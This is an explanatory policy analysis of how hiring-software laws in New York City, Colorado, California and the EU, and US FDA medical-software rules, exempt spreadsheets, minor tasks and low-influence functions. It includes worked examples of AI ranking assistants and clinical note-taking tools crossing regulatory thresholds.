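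## Hiring and other decision software: exemptions for spreadsheets and minor tasks

Whether a rule covers AI in office software matters more in hiring than in federal agencies' AI inventories, because an applicant whom a program ranks last may never get an interview. New York City, Colorado and California all name spreadsheets in their exemptions, while the European Union's AI Act exempts minor tasks. All four attach conditions, most of which concern how much the software's output influences the decision. An employer can change that influence without changing the software, and outsiders can rarely tell how much the output matters.

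### New York City's exclusion

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the audit, which compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups, and must tell applicants that it uses the tool. The employer may keep using a tool that performs badly in the audit, as long as it publishes the figures.

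The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines these tools with a functional test. The tool must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer must use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The code excludes any tool that does not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" such decisions and has no material effect on people. Its examples include junk email filters, firewalls and any "calculator, spreadsheet, database, data set, or other compilation of data".

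The condition probably applies to all the examples, so a spreadsheet that ranks applicants is not excluded, although a recruiter in a hurry could think every spreadsheet is exempt. If so, the exclusion removes almost nothing, since a tool that plays no part in decisions would not have met the definition anyway. It mainly reassures personnel departments, which can see at once that their antivirus software doesn't need a bias audit. The condition has also helped the list age well, because if a spreadsheet gains an assistant that ranks people, the exclusion stops applying to it without any amendment.

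### How the city narrowed "substantially assist"

The council did not define how much assistance is "substantial". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, proposed a definition in September 2022 that narrowed some of the council's broad wording, according to Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022). The research institute Data & Society objected in Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposal defined the tools too narrowly and could weaken the law. The department issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing the law on 5 July, the date given in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. Under these rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision in only three situations:

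- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The second situation can produce odd results. Suppose one employer gives an AI score 49% of the weight and an interview 51%. The law does not cover the score, because the interview outweighs it. Another employer gives its AI score 24% and four other criteria 19% each. The law covers that score, although it counts for about half as much as the first employer's.

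Few recruiters calculate weights, so one who looks at a ranking and then reads some of the applications could honestly call the ranking either the main factor or a minor one. The rules also cover only techniques in which a computer helps choose the inputs or their weights. A formula whose weights the recruiter typed in is therefore outside the law, even if the recruiter follows its results without question.

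### The search for published audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did once the law applied. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained Cornell University students searched employers' websites as a determined job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for a bias audit and a notice to applicants. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

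| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a covered tool. If half of the 267 employers with jobs in the city did, about 10% of them had published an audit. If only a tenth did, the figure would be about 52%. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply. An employer might use no such tool, might have decided its tool was out of scope, or might have emailed its notices, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs.

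Consumer Reports also wrote to the employers for the study, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Another published an audit under a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool. Some employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That does not exempt a tool, because the rules also cover tools given more weight than any other criterion.

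Employers also have a reason not to publish because a poor audit result could expose them to a discrimination lawsuit. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, officials may look more closely if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city's fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but an employer might expect a lawsuit to cost more.

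### Definition or enforcement?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller adds that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. The figures below come from *Null Compliance* and a technology vendor's blog article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

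| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 23 of 26 replying employers said the law did not apply | Definition, or no tool in use |
| The city found 1 problem at 32 companies; state auditors found at least 17 potential ones | Enforcement |
| The city's helpline routed 3 of 12 test calls correctly | Enforcement |
| The city received 2 complaints in two years | Either |

The review of the 32 companies is the clearest evidence of poor enforcement. State auditors found far more problems than the city did in the same published audits, so the difference came from how well each group checked. The small number of complaints is harder to interpret, because applicants may not know that software screened them, and an employer that considers its tool out of scope has no reason to tell them.

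The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and more city-initiated checks. These measures should help with employers that publish poor audits, but they can't do much about an employer that gives its AI score 49% of the weight, because that employer is obeying the rules. A separate problem is that the city leaves publication to each employer and keeps no central register of audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

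### Colorado's first law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI, meaning any system that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about a person's job, loan, housing or similar matters. The law exempted 18 listed technologies, including calculators, databases and spreadsheets, unless they met the same test.

The condition repeats the definition, so the list exempts only tools the definition already leaves out. Like New York's list, it could hardly go out of date, but it gave employers no more certainty than the definition did.

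The law treated an AI output as a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". This is partly a capability test, so a ranking could count even if the recruiter ignored it. The law also required an organisation using a high-risk system to assess the system's effects every year, and again within 90 days after the vendor released a substantial modification. But this requirement applied only to systems already classed as high-risk, so an employer would have had to notice for itself that an ordinary spreadsheet had become one.

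None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the law's start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 executive order as excessive state regulation, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it in April, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

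### Colorado's replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the 2024 law. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies mainly on notices, correction of wrong data and human review after an unfavourable decision. It covers automated decision-making technology that organisations use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". This test is narrower than the one in the 2024 law, under which it was enough that an output could change the result.

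The new law exempts a spreadsheet only if it requires human analysis and uses no machine learning, foundation models or large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An earlier draft by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) limited the exemption to spreadsheets that require human analysis. The new law's exemption depends partly on technique, so adding an AI assistant that only writes formulas could end it. Losing the exemption would seldom matter, because an employer has duties under the law only if an output materially influences a decision about someone.

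When the legislature corrected the entry for spreadsheets, it removed a protection from the rest of the list. The 2024 law's "unless" clause applied to every entry, but 13 of the new list's 14 entries, including databases, have no condition. Many employers keep applications in a database, and a vendor could add the same ranking assistant to it. Read literally, Colorado's law would then cover the assistant in a spreadsheet but exempt it in a database. A court could avoid this result by treating the assistant as a separate technology, but the text doesn't require it to.

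The law also excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. It requires developers to notify customers when a new version is likely to change a covered tool's outputs or stated use, but only if they marketed, configured or licensed the tool to influence consequential decisions. The maker of an all-purpose spreadsheet could therefore add an AI assistant without notifying customers.

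The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the state must also adopt rules on notices and human review before the law takes effect.

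### Two meanings of a minor factor

In August 2026 the attorney general's office asked for comments on what "materially influence" should mean. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gives two options. Under the first, an output is minor only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it can also be minor if other information played a significantly larger role.

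The options would produce different results when candidates are closely matched. Suppose a recruiter interviews two finalists, finds them equally good and picks the one the software ranked higher. The ranking settled the decision, so it was not trivial under the first option. Under the second, the employer could argue that the interviews mattered far more because they had eliminated everyone else.

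Both options presume that a ranking or score had a material influence on the final decision if it concerned the person affected, it matched that decision, and either the decision-maker saw it beforehand or the employer used it to filter what the decision-maker saw. The employer can then offer evidence to the contrary. Under the first option, this could be a record of the recruiter's own judgement from before the ranking was available, or proof that a consistently applied rule, such as a minimum grade, determined the decision.

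The office published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of compliance. He also complained that the office had published no estimate of the rules' cost to businesses. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

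### California's rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also apply from 1 January 2027, but they are much easier to avoid. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

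The rules exempt spreadsheets, calculators, databases and similar tools as long as they do not replace human decision-making. A 2024 draft would have covered a manager who uses a spreadsheet to find what the firm's best managers have in common, then promotes the junior staff who share those traits. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' scores for each candidate would have been exempt, because that manager is only organising other people's judgements.

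Even an influential tool can fall outside California's rules if a qualified person reviews its output properly. The rules also leave out many smaller employers because they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. A business is covered if it has about $28 million or more in annual revenue, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado sets no minimum size and also covers non-profits.

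### Minor tasks under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not list exempt products such as spreadsheets. It starts with a list of uses that it treats as high-risk, in Annex III, and then lets some systems out. The list has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

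The employment entry includes systems that providers intend for recruitment, in particular to analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates. Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

Article 6(3) takes a system out of the high-risk category if it meets one of four conditions and poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The examples come mostly from the Act's preamble.

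| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Detecting duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of a human activity already completed | Polishing the wording of a finished document |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person reviews it properly | Checking whether a teacher graded some pupils unusually |
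| It prepares for an assessment | Translating or indexing documents |

Colorado's 2024 law borrowed the first and third conditions almost word for word. But under the EU's law, unlike Colorado's, a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Ranking applicants on their experience is almost certainly profiling. So a provider can exempt a tool that removes duplicate applications, but not one that sorts the remaining applicants by merit, even if a recruiter carefully checks the results.

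The European Commission can revise both parts of this structure without a new Act. It can add uses to Annex III if they fall within one of the eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already there, and it can remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. It can also add or change the four conditions, and must delete one when solid evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. No change to the conditions may lower the overall level of protection, and the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can veto any of these changes. The Commission must consider every year whether the list needs amending. These powers should make correction faster than in San Diego, where the city council must pass an ordinance to fix an entry. But the Commission can't add a ninth area, so covering a risky use outside the eight would still require legislation.

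High-risk systems on the Annex III list were due to come under the Act's main requirements on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so for older products the redesign itself is the re-review trigger. (Different rules and dates apply to general-purpose AI models, some of which the Act singles out by training compute.)

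### One spreadsheet under four laws

Suppose a large retailer recruits in New York City, Colorado, California and the EU. It keeps applications in an ordinary spreadsheet, and its recruiters read every row. None of the four laws covers the spreadsheet. In January 2028 its vendor adds an AI assistant, and a recruiter with 100 applicants for one job asks it to rank them.

In one office, the recruiter invites the top 20 and rejects the other 80 without reading their applications. In another, the recruiter sees the ranking but also reads all 100 applications and has full authority to choose. The table assumes that each law stays as it stood in December 2026 and that Colorado adopts the presumption in its August draft.

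| Law | Deciding words | Ranking alone selects 20 | Recruiter also reads all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Covered only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Covered | Presumed covered where the ranking and decision agree |
| California | "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter understands and analyses the ranking |
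| EU | "profiling" | High-risk | High-risk |

New York's rules can cover the first office's software even if it does not make the final hiring decision. In 2023 the department told employers that a covered decision can come earlier in the process, according to *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law* (Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm, 2023). Windels Marx's *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI Hiring Tools* uses almost the same example, with 80 of 100 applicants rejected solely on a ranking, and concludes that the law would probably apply.

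Colorado also exempts technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in natural language, if the vendor's terms of use prohibit using it in consequential decisions and nobody intends to use it in one. The retailer would not qualify, because the recruiter does intend to. California's law would cover the first office's ranking, but the retailer might not have to let applicants opt out. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, provided that they work and do not discriminate unlawfully.

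In the EU, the result depends on who gave the assistant its purpose. If the vendor advertises it for sorting job applications, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor sells it for general office work and the retailer turns it into a recruitment tool, the Act may treat the retailer as the provider. A single request from a recruiter might be enough for this, and the retailer would then have to meet requirements written mainly for software companies.

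Now suppose the assistant writes a short summary of each applicant instead of ranking them, with comments such as "limited leadership experience". A recruiter might rely on those comments just as heavily. New York's law may not apply, because a paragraph of prose is not really a "simplified output". Colorado exempts tools used solely to summarise, but its draft rules count any opinion or "characterization" of a person as an inference, and that includes the comment about leadership. The EU would probably still treat the tool as profiling. The format doesn't change the result in California, where the test depends on what the recruiter does. As vendors replace scores with written summaries, New York's law could cover fewer tools while software influences more decisions.

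### Letting employers judge themselves

A test of "substantial" influence lets the organisation with the most to lose decide whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. An employer could also have someone approve each ranking without really reviewing it. Yew and colleagues predict such "human veneers".

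There are good reasons for relying on the employer's own account. Regulators often let firms make the first decision about whether a rule applies to them, and only the employer knows what its recruiters did with a score. Two employers with the same software can also treat applicants very differently. A law that made no allowance for this would regulate a recruiter who reads every application as strictly as one who reads none, which is roughly how the EU treats ranking tools. New York's approach is weak mainly because an employer can make this judgement privately, without filing its reasoning, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

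The EU AI Act leaves less to providers' judgement and requires them to disclose more of it. A provider can't use the four conditions to exempt a system that profiles people, whatever it believes about the system's influence. If it claims an exemption for another listed system, it must document its reasons before selling the system, give them to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The provider still decides first whether a system is exempt, but investigators can start from the database's list of exempt systems.

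Colorado's presumption would also help by giving employers a reason to keep evidence. If a recruiter records a view before opening the ranking, an investigator can compare that view with the final decision. Without such a record, an employer whose choices closely follow the software would struggle to show that the software was a minor factor. The state's law also requires employers to keep records of their compliance for three years. But only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and review duties, usually after giving the employer 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time post.

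## Medical software: exemptions that depend on what each function does

The tests for hiring software in New York, Colorado and California depend on how far a recruiter relies on it, and US medical device law has a similar test for doctors. Since 2016 it has exempted software that advises a clinician, provided (among other conditions) that the clinician can check the basis for the advice. The law classifies each function of a product separately, so a company can add a regulated feature without bringing the rest of the product under regulation. Congress has not changed these exemptions since it wrote them, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, narrowed its reading of them in 2022 and relaxed it in 2026.

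### The five exemptions

In US law, a medical device is an article that someone intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body. This is a functional test, and it can cover a computer program as easily as a scalpel. Many devices need FDA's clearance or approval before a company may sell them. In December 2016 Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to take five kinds of software function out of the definition. The amended statute, as govinfo publishes it, exempts functions intended for:

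- (A) administrative support, such as billing, appointment schedules and inventory
- (B) encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease
- (C) keeping electronic patient records equivalent to a paper chart, if health professionals created or reviewed the records, the records are part of certified health software, and the function does not interpret them for diagnosis or treatment
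- (D) storing, transferring or displaying laboratory results and other device data, unless the function interprets them
- (E) supporting the decisions of health professionals, within limits

Entries (C) and (D) account for software that later gains the ability to interpret the data it stores. If a hospital adds an AI model to its records program to check charts for signs of disease, that function immediately loses the exemption in (C). San Diego, by contrast, exempts records management systems regardless of what they do. FDA updated its own regulations to match the Act only in April 2021, in a rule also available on govinfo.

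All five entries depend on what the software's maker intends. A general office chatbot does not become a medical device just because a doctor asks it for a diagnosis.

### Four criteria for decision support

Entry (E) matters most for AI. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) divides it into four criteria, and a function must meet all of them to be exempt:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as an electrocardiogram.
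2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. A program that reads a radiologist's written report can be exempt, but one that reads the scan itself can't. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The third criterion limits who may receive the advice. FDA treats recommendations to patients or their carers as a device function, so software that advises a nurse can be exempt, while software that gives the same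 advice to a patient is regulated.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the maker identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the patient information relevant to each recommendation, including any missing data. Two of FDA's examples are programs that only offer a list of options to a professional who has time to think. The first lists treatments for advanced kidney disease, and it passes because it names the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient matches them. The second, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables led to the suggestion.

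### One product, several classifications

A hospital's main computer system may handle billing, charts, laboratory results and drug warnings. If one regulated feature made the whole system a medical device, the vendor would have to submit the billing software for review too or leave the feature out. If the system's general purpose exempted everything in it, the vendor could sell a diagnostic tool without review by building it into a scheduling program.

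The Cures Act avoids both results. It forbids FDA from regulating an exempt function as a device merely because the same product contains a device function. When reviewing the device function, FDA may still consider how the exempt one affects it. Suppose an exempt function stores patients' weights and a regulated one uses them to calculate drug doses. FDA could check whether the calculator gives a dangerous dose when someone enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, notes that a product can therefore remain partly under FDA's authority even when most of its functions are exempt.

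When a vendor adds a feature, only the new function needs classifying. But the vendor classifies it itself, and if it decides the function is exempt, it has no duty to tell FDA. The EU's AI Act at least requires a provider that exempts a listed system to register it.

### The power to bring a function back

Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees FDA, regulate an exempt function that turns out to be dangerous. The Secretary must find that using it "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". To decide this, the Secretary considers how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far it is meant to support a professional's judgement, whether the professional has a reasonable chance to review the basis for its output, and who will use the software and where. The Secretary then publishes a proposed order with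 the evidence, allows at least 30 days for comment, and issues a final order.

This power covers only entries (C) to (E), which are patient records, data display and decision support. It does not cover administrative or wellness software. Separately, none of the exemptions applies to software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device.

FDA describes the power in a footnote to its 2026 guidance but cites no order made under it. To use it, FDA would need evidence of danger, which the exemptions make harder to collect. Makers of regulated devices must report certain injuries and malfunctions to FDA, but makers of exempt software need not. FDA's December 2024 report on exempt software found more benefits than risks to patients. However, Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) notes that the agency also acknowledged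 it might be undercounting harms because of this reporting gap.

The Cures Act requires such a report every two years. FDA's 2024 report was the fourth, and drew on information about US patients from the two years to July 2024. For the next report, FDA asked for comments by 13 August 2026. These reports give the exempt categories a regular review, which none of the city ordinances provides, but they do not bring any function back under regulation.

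### How FDA's reading changed

FDA published a draft of its decision support guidance in 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reports that the final version significantly narrowed the exemption, excluding various functions that were eligible under the draft. The change came mainly in the third criterion. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA now required that exempt software give no "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" and not support time-critical decisions. Neither condition is in the statute, which refers only to "supporting or providing recommendations".

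FDA was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor who sees one answer, or who has two minutes to act, is less likely to question the software. But under the rule on specific outputs, a program that recommended one antibiotic was a device, while one that listed two might be exempt. A maker could have tried to escape regulation by adding a second, inferior drug.

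FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026. The new version kept the rule that a specific output fails the third criterion, but added that FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the function meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) compares the old and new treatment of single recommendations and risk scores. FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a hurried doctor cannot review the basis for advice. On 29 January, it issued a corrected version that deleted a leftover reference to urgency under the third criterion.

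On the same day as the first revision, FDA replaced its 2019 policy on wellness products. The table compares some typical functions before and after these changes.

| Function | Before January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for a doctor and shows the basis | Exempt | Exempt |
| Recommends the one clinically appropriate antibiotic | Device | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce |
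| Predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from routine data | Device | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts a heart attack within 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |
| Estimates blood pressure from a wristband for wellness | Device, according to a 2025 warning letter | Wellness product, on conditions |

In the second and third rows, FDA changed only its enforcement and still considers these functions devices. It could resume enforcing the requirements without Congress changing the law. A company that relies on FDA's forbearance therefore has less security than one whose software meets the statutory exemption.

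The same division applies to wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the statute excludes software for a healthy lifestyle only if it has no connection with disease. An app that claims to help people live well with diabetes by encouraging a balanced diet is not excluded, so it depends on FDA's decision not to enforce its requirements.

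### WHOOP and the meaning of intended use

The last row of the table comes from a dispute between FDA and WHOOP, a Boston company that sells fitness bands that track sleep, exercise and recovery. In 2025 WHOOP was offering a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure once a day and displays a range and a midpoint. FDA met the company twice in May. Its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, stated that the feature was a medical device and that selling it without authorisation was illegal.

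WHOOP, which was selling to athletes, argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosing or treating any disease. It described the estimates as a way to understand how blood pressure affects "performance and well-being", and claimed the exemption for healthy lifestyle software in entry (B). On this reading, the maker's stated purpose largely decides the intended use.

FDA considered what the product did as well as what the company said about it. Under its regulations, a product's design and the circumstances of its sale can also show intent. The agency argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says. It had cleared other blood pressure products as devices even though their labels didn't mention a disease. WHOOP's feature also displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and the company advertised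 "medical-grade" insights. FDA added that some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension despite the disclaimers.

Both readings cause problems if applied consistently. FDA's could make a fitness tracker that measures pulse a device, because an abnormal pulse is associated with heart disease, yet FDA treats pulse monitors for exercise as wellness products. WHOOP's could let the maker of an ordinary blood pressure cuff avoid review by advertising it to runners. The cuff would still show the same number, and a falsely low one could reassure someone who needed treatment. FDA's wellness policy also requires products to be low-risk, and its letter gave this danger as a reason why blood pressure estimates were not.

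FDA could not use its power to bring exempt functions back under regulation, because that power does not cover wellness software. It had to show that the feature had never been exempt. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called FDA's approach aggressive. They noted that less than a month earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Congress he wanted all Americans to use wearables, naming WHOOP among his examples. WHOOP said in August that it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

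FDA then changed its policy. Its *General Wellness* (2026) allows non-invasive products to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose if they are solely for wellness. The product must not guide medical treatment or substitute for an authorised device, and any values that resemble clinical ones must be validated. One of FDA's examples is a wristband that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess "activity and recovery", much like WHOOP's product. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* calls the new policy a step back from the position in the warning letter.

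FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the case on 17 June 2026, eleven months after the warning. It cited the new guidance and changes that WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, but did not describe those changes. FDA wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified", and that the letter did not cover other modifications. It did not concede that the feature was exempt under the statute. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP had stood by the accuracy of its estimates, which it said it had validated against clinical readings.

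In *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), Covington expects a few ambiguities to make the new policy hard to apply. A company must validate its blood pressure values, but it loses the wellness policy's protection if it advertises "clinical accuracy". A wristband may tell a user with a very high reading that seeing a professional may be helpful, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name hypertension. To give that clearer warning, the company must treat the wristband as a device.

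### Approving updates in advance

Software that is already regulated has the opposite problem. A maker usually gets clearance by notifying FDA and showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (its predicate). Significant changes can require another notification, which is a slow process for developers who want to retrain an AI program every few months.

Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan, in a section of the statute on govinfo. It works in three steps:

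1. The maker submits a plan with its notification, describing changes that would otherwise need a new one.
2. FDA may clear the plan if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate with them. It can require performance standards, labelling, and notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.
3. The maker can then make any change consistent with the plan without notifying FDA again.

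For example, the plan for a cleared program that looks for lung nodules on chest scans might allow the maker to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed test set. The maker could immediately release an update that met this standard. Adding detection of broken ribs would fall outside the plan, so the maker would need to consider a new notification.

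FDA and the maker agree on this re-review trigger before the change happens, whereas Seattle's rule on material changes sends a department back to the council afterwards. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the statute also requires it to use the existing device's original version, before any changes under that device's plan. Otherwise each generation of devices could resemble the last while moving further from anything FDA had examined.

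A plan can't help FDA notice when exempt software becomes a device, because plans apply only to devices that FDA clears or approves, and exempt software never goes through that review.

### A note-taking assistant begins to suggest diagnoses

Suppose a hospital's certified records system includes an AI assistant that listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. If the assistant only records what people said, it is probably exempt under (C) as part of the patient record. The vendor then considers adding several functions, each in a separate update.

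| New function | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses, with the patient's findings and the guideline behind each | Exempt under (E) | Meets all four criteria |
| Names one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce | Specific output, but the only appropriate one |
| Names one diagnosis while several remain plausible | Device | Specific output |
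| Diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough on the recording | Device | Analyses a signal |
| Warns that the patient may be developing sepsis | Device | Urgent decision |
| Sends the list of diagnoses to the patient | Device | User is not a health professional |

The note-taking function stays exempt in every row. If the vendor seeks clearance for the sepsis warning, FDA can still examine the notes that the warning relies on. An assistant that records "no fever" as "fever" could trigger a false warning, and the opposite mistake could suppress a correct one.

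The vendor could also cross a boundary unintentionally. Say it releases the first function, then replaces the language model behind it with a newer one that often gives a single disease where the old one listed four. The screen and the marketing are the same, but the function has moved from the first row of the table to the third. Nobody outside the company would know unless a doctor complained, and the vendor might not notice either unless it tested the outputs after the change.

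Doctors might also ask the assistant what is wrong with the patient. A vendor that sells it only for taking notes could argue that it never intended this use, but FDA would probably look at the design too, as it did with WHOOP's coloured gauge. The vendor's argument would be weak if the assistant had a prominent "ask about this patient" button, and much stronger if it blocked such questions.

### Are the criteria too vague?

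Lawyers have complained about the wording since the Act passed. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* points out that entry (E) uses "analyze" both in the exemption and in the exception to it. An exempt program may analyse medical information but not a signal, so its status depends on which of the two its input is.

FDA's distinction between individual measurements and patterns leaves many cases unclear. In its examples, a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry can remain exempt, but one that compares several measurements of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, over 24 hours is analysing a pattern and is not exempt. FDA acknowledges a "continuum" between single and continuous measurements and gives examples instead of a numerical limit. A limit would be clearer, but makers could design around it by sampling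 slightly less often.

The 2022 guidance did not define a "time-critical" decision, as National Law Review noted. The 2026 version similarly leaves open who decides whether only one option is "clinically appropriate", and by what standard, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Doctors often disagree about this, and the developer has to predict their answer before the software is used for a patient.

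Still, FDA gives developers far more help than New York gives employers with the meaning of "substantially assist". Its guidance describes 32 functions that it regards as devices, with a reason for each, and many more that it does not regard as devices. The examples work like Kaplow's rules, because a company whose product matches one needs little legal advice. They are less useful for AI products, because the decision support guidance mentions AI only in passing and the wellness guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not specifically address AI-enabled products.

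### Can a doctor review a fluent explanation?

Congress assumed that if software explains its recommendations, the doctor still makes the decision. This made sense for a program that matches a patient to a published guideline, since the doctor can check the guideline. Large language models weaken the assumption because they can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, and the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it. A doctor who reads a convincing explanation may wrongly believe they have checked the answer.

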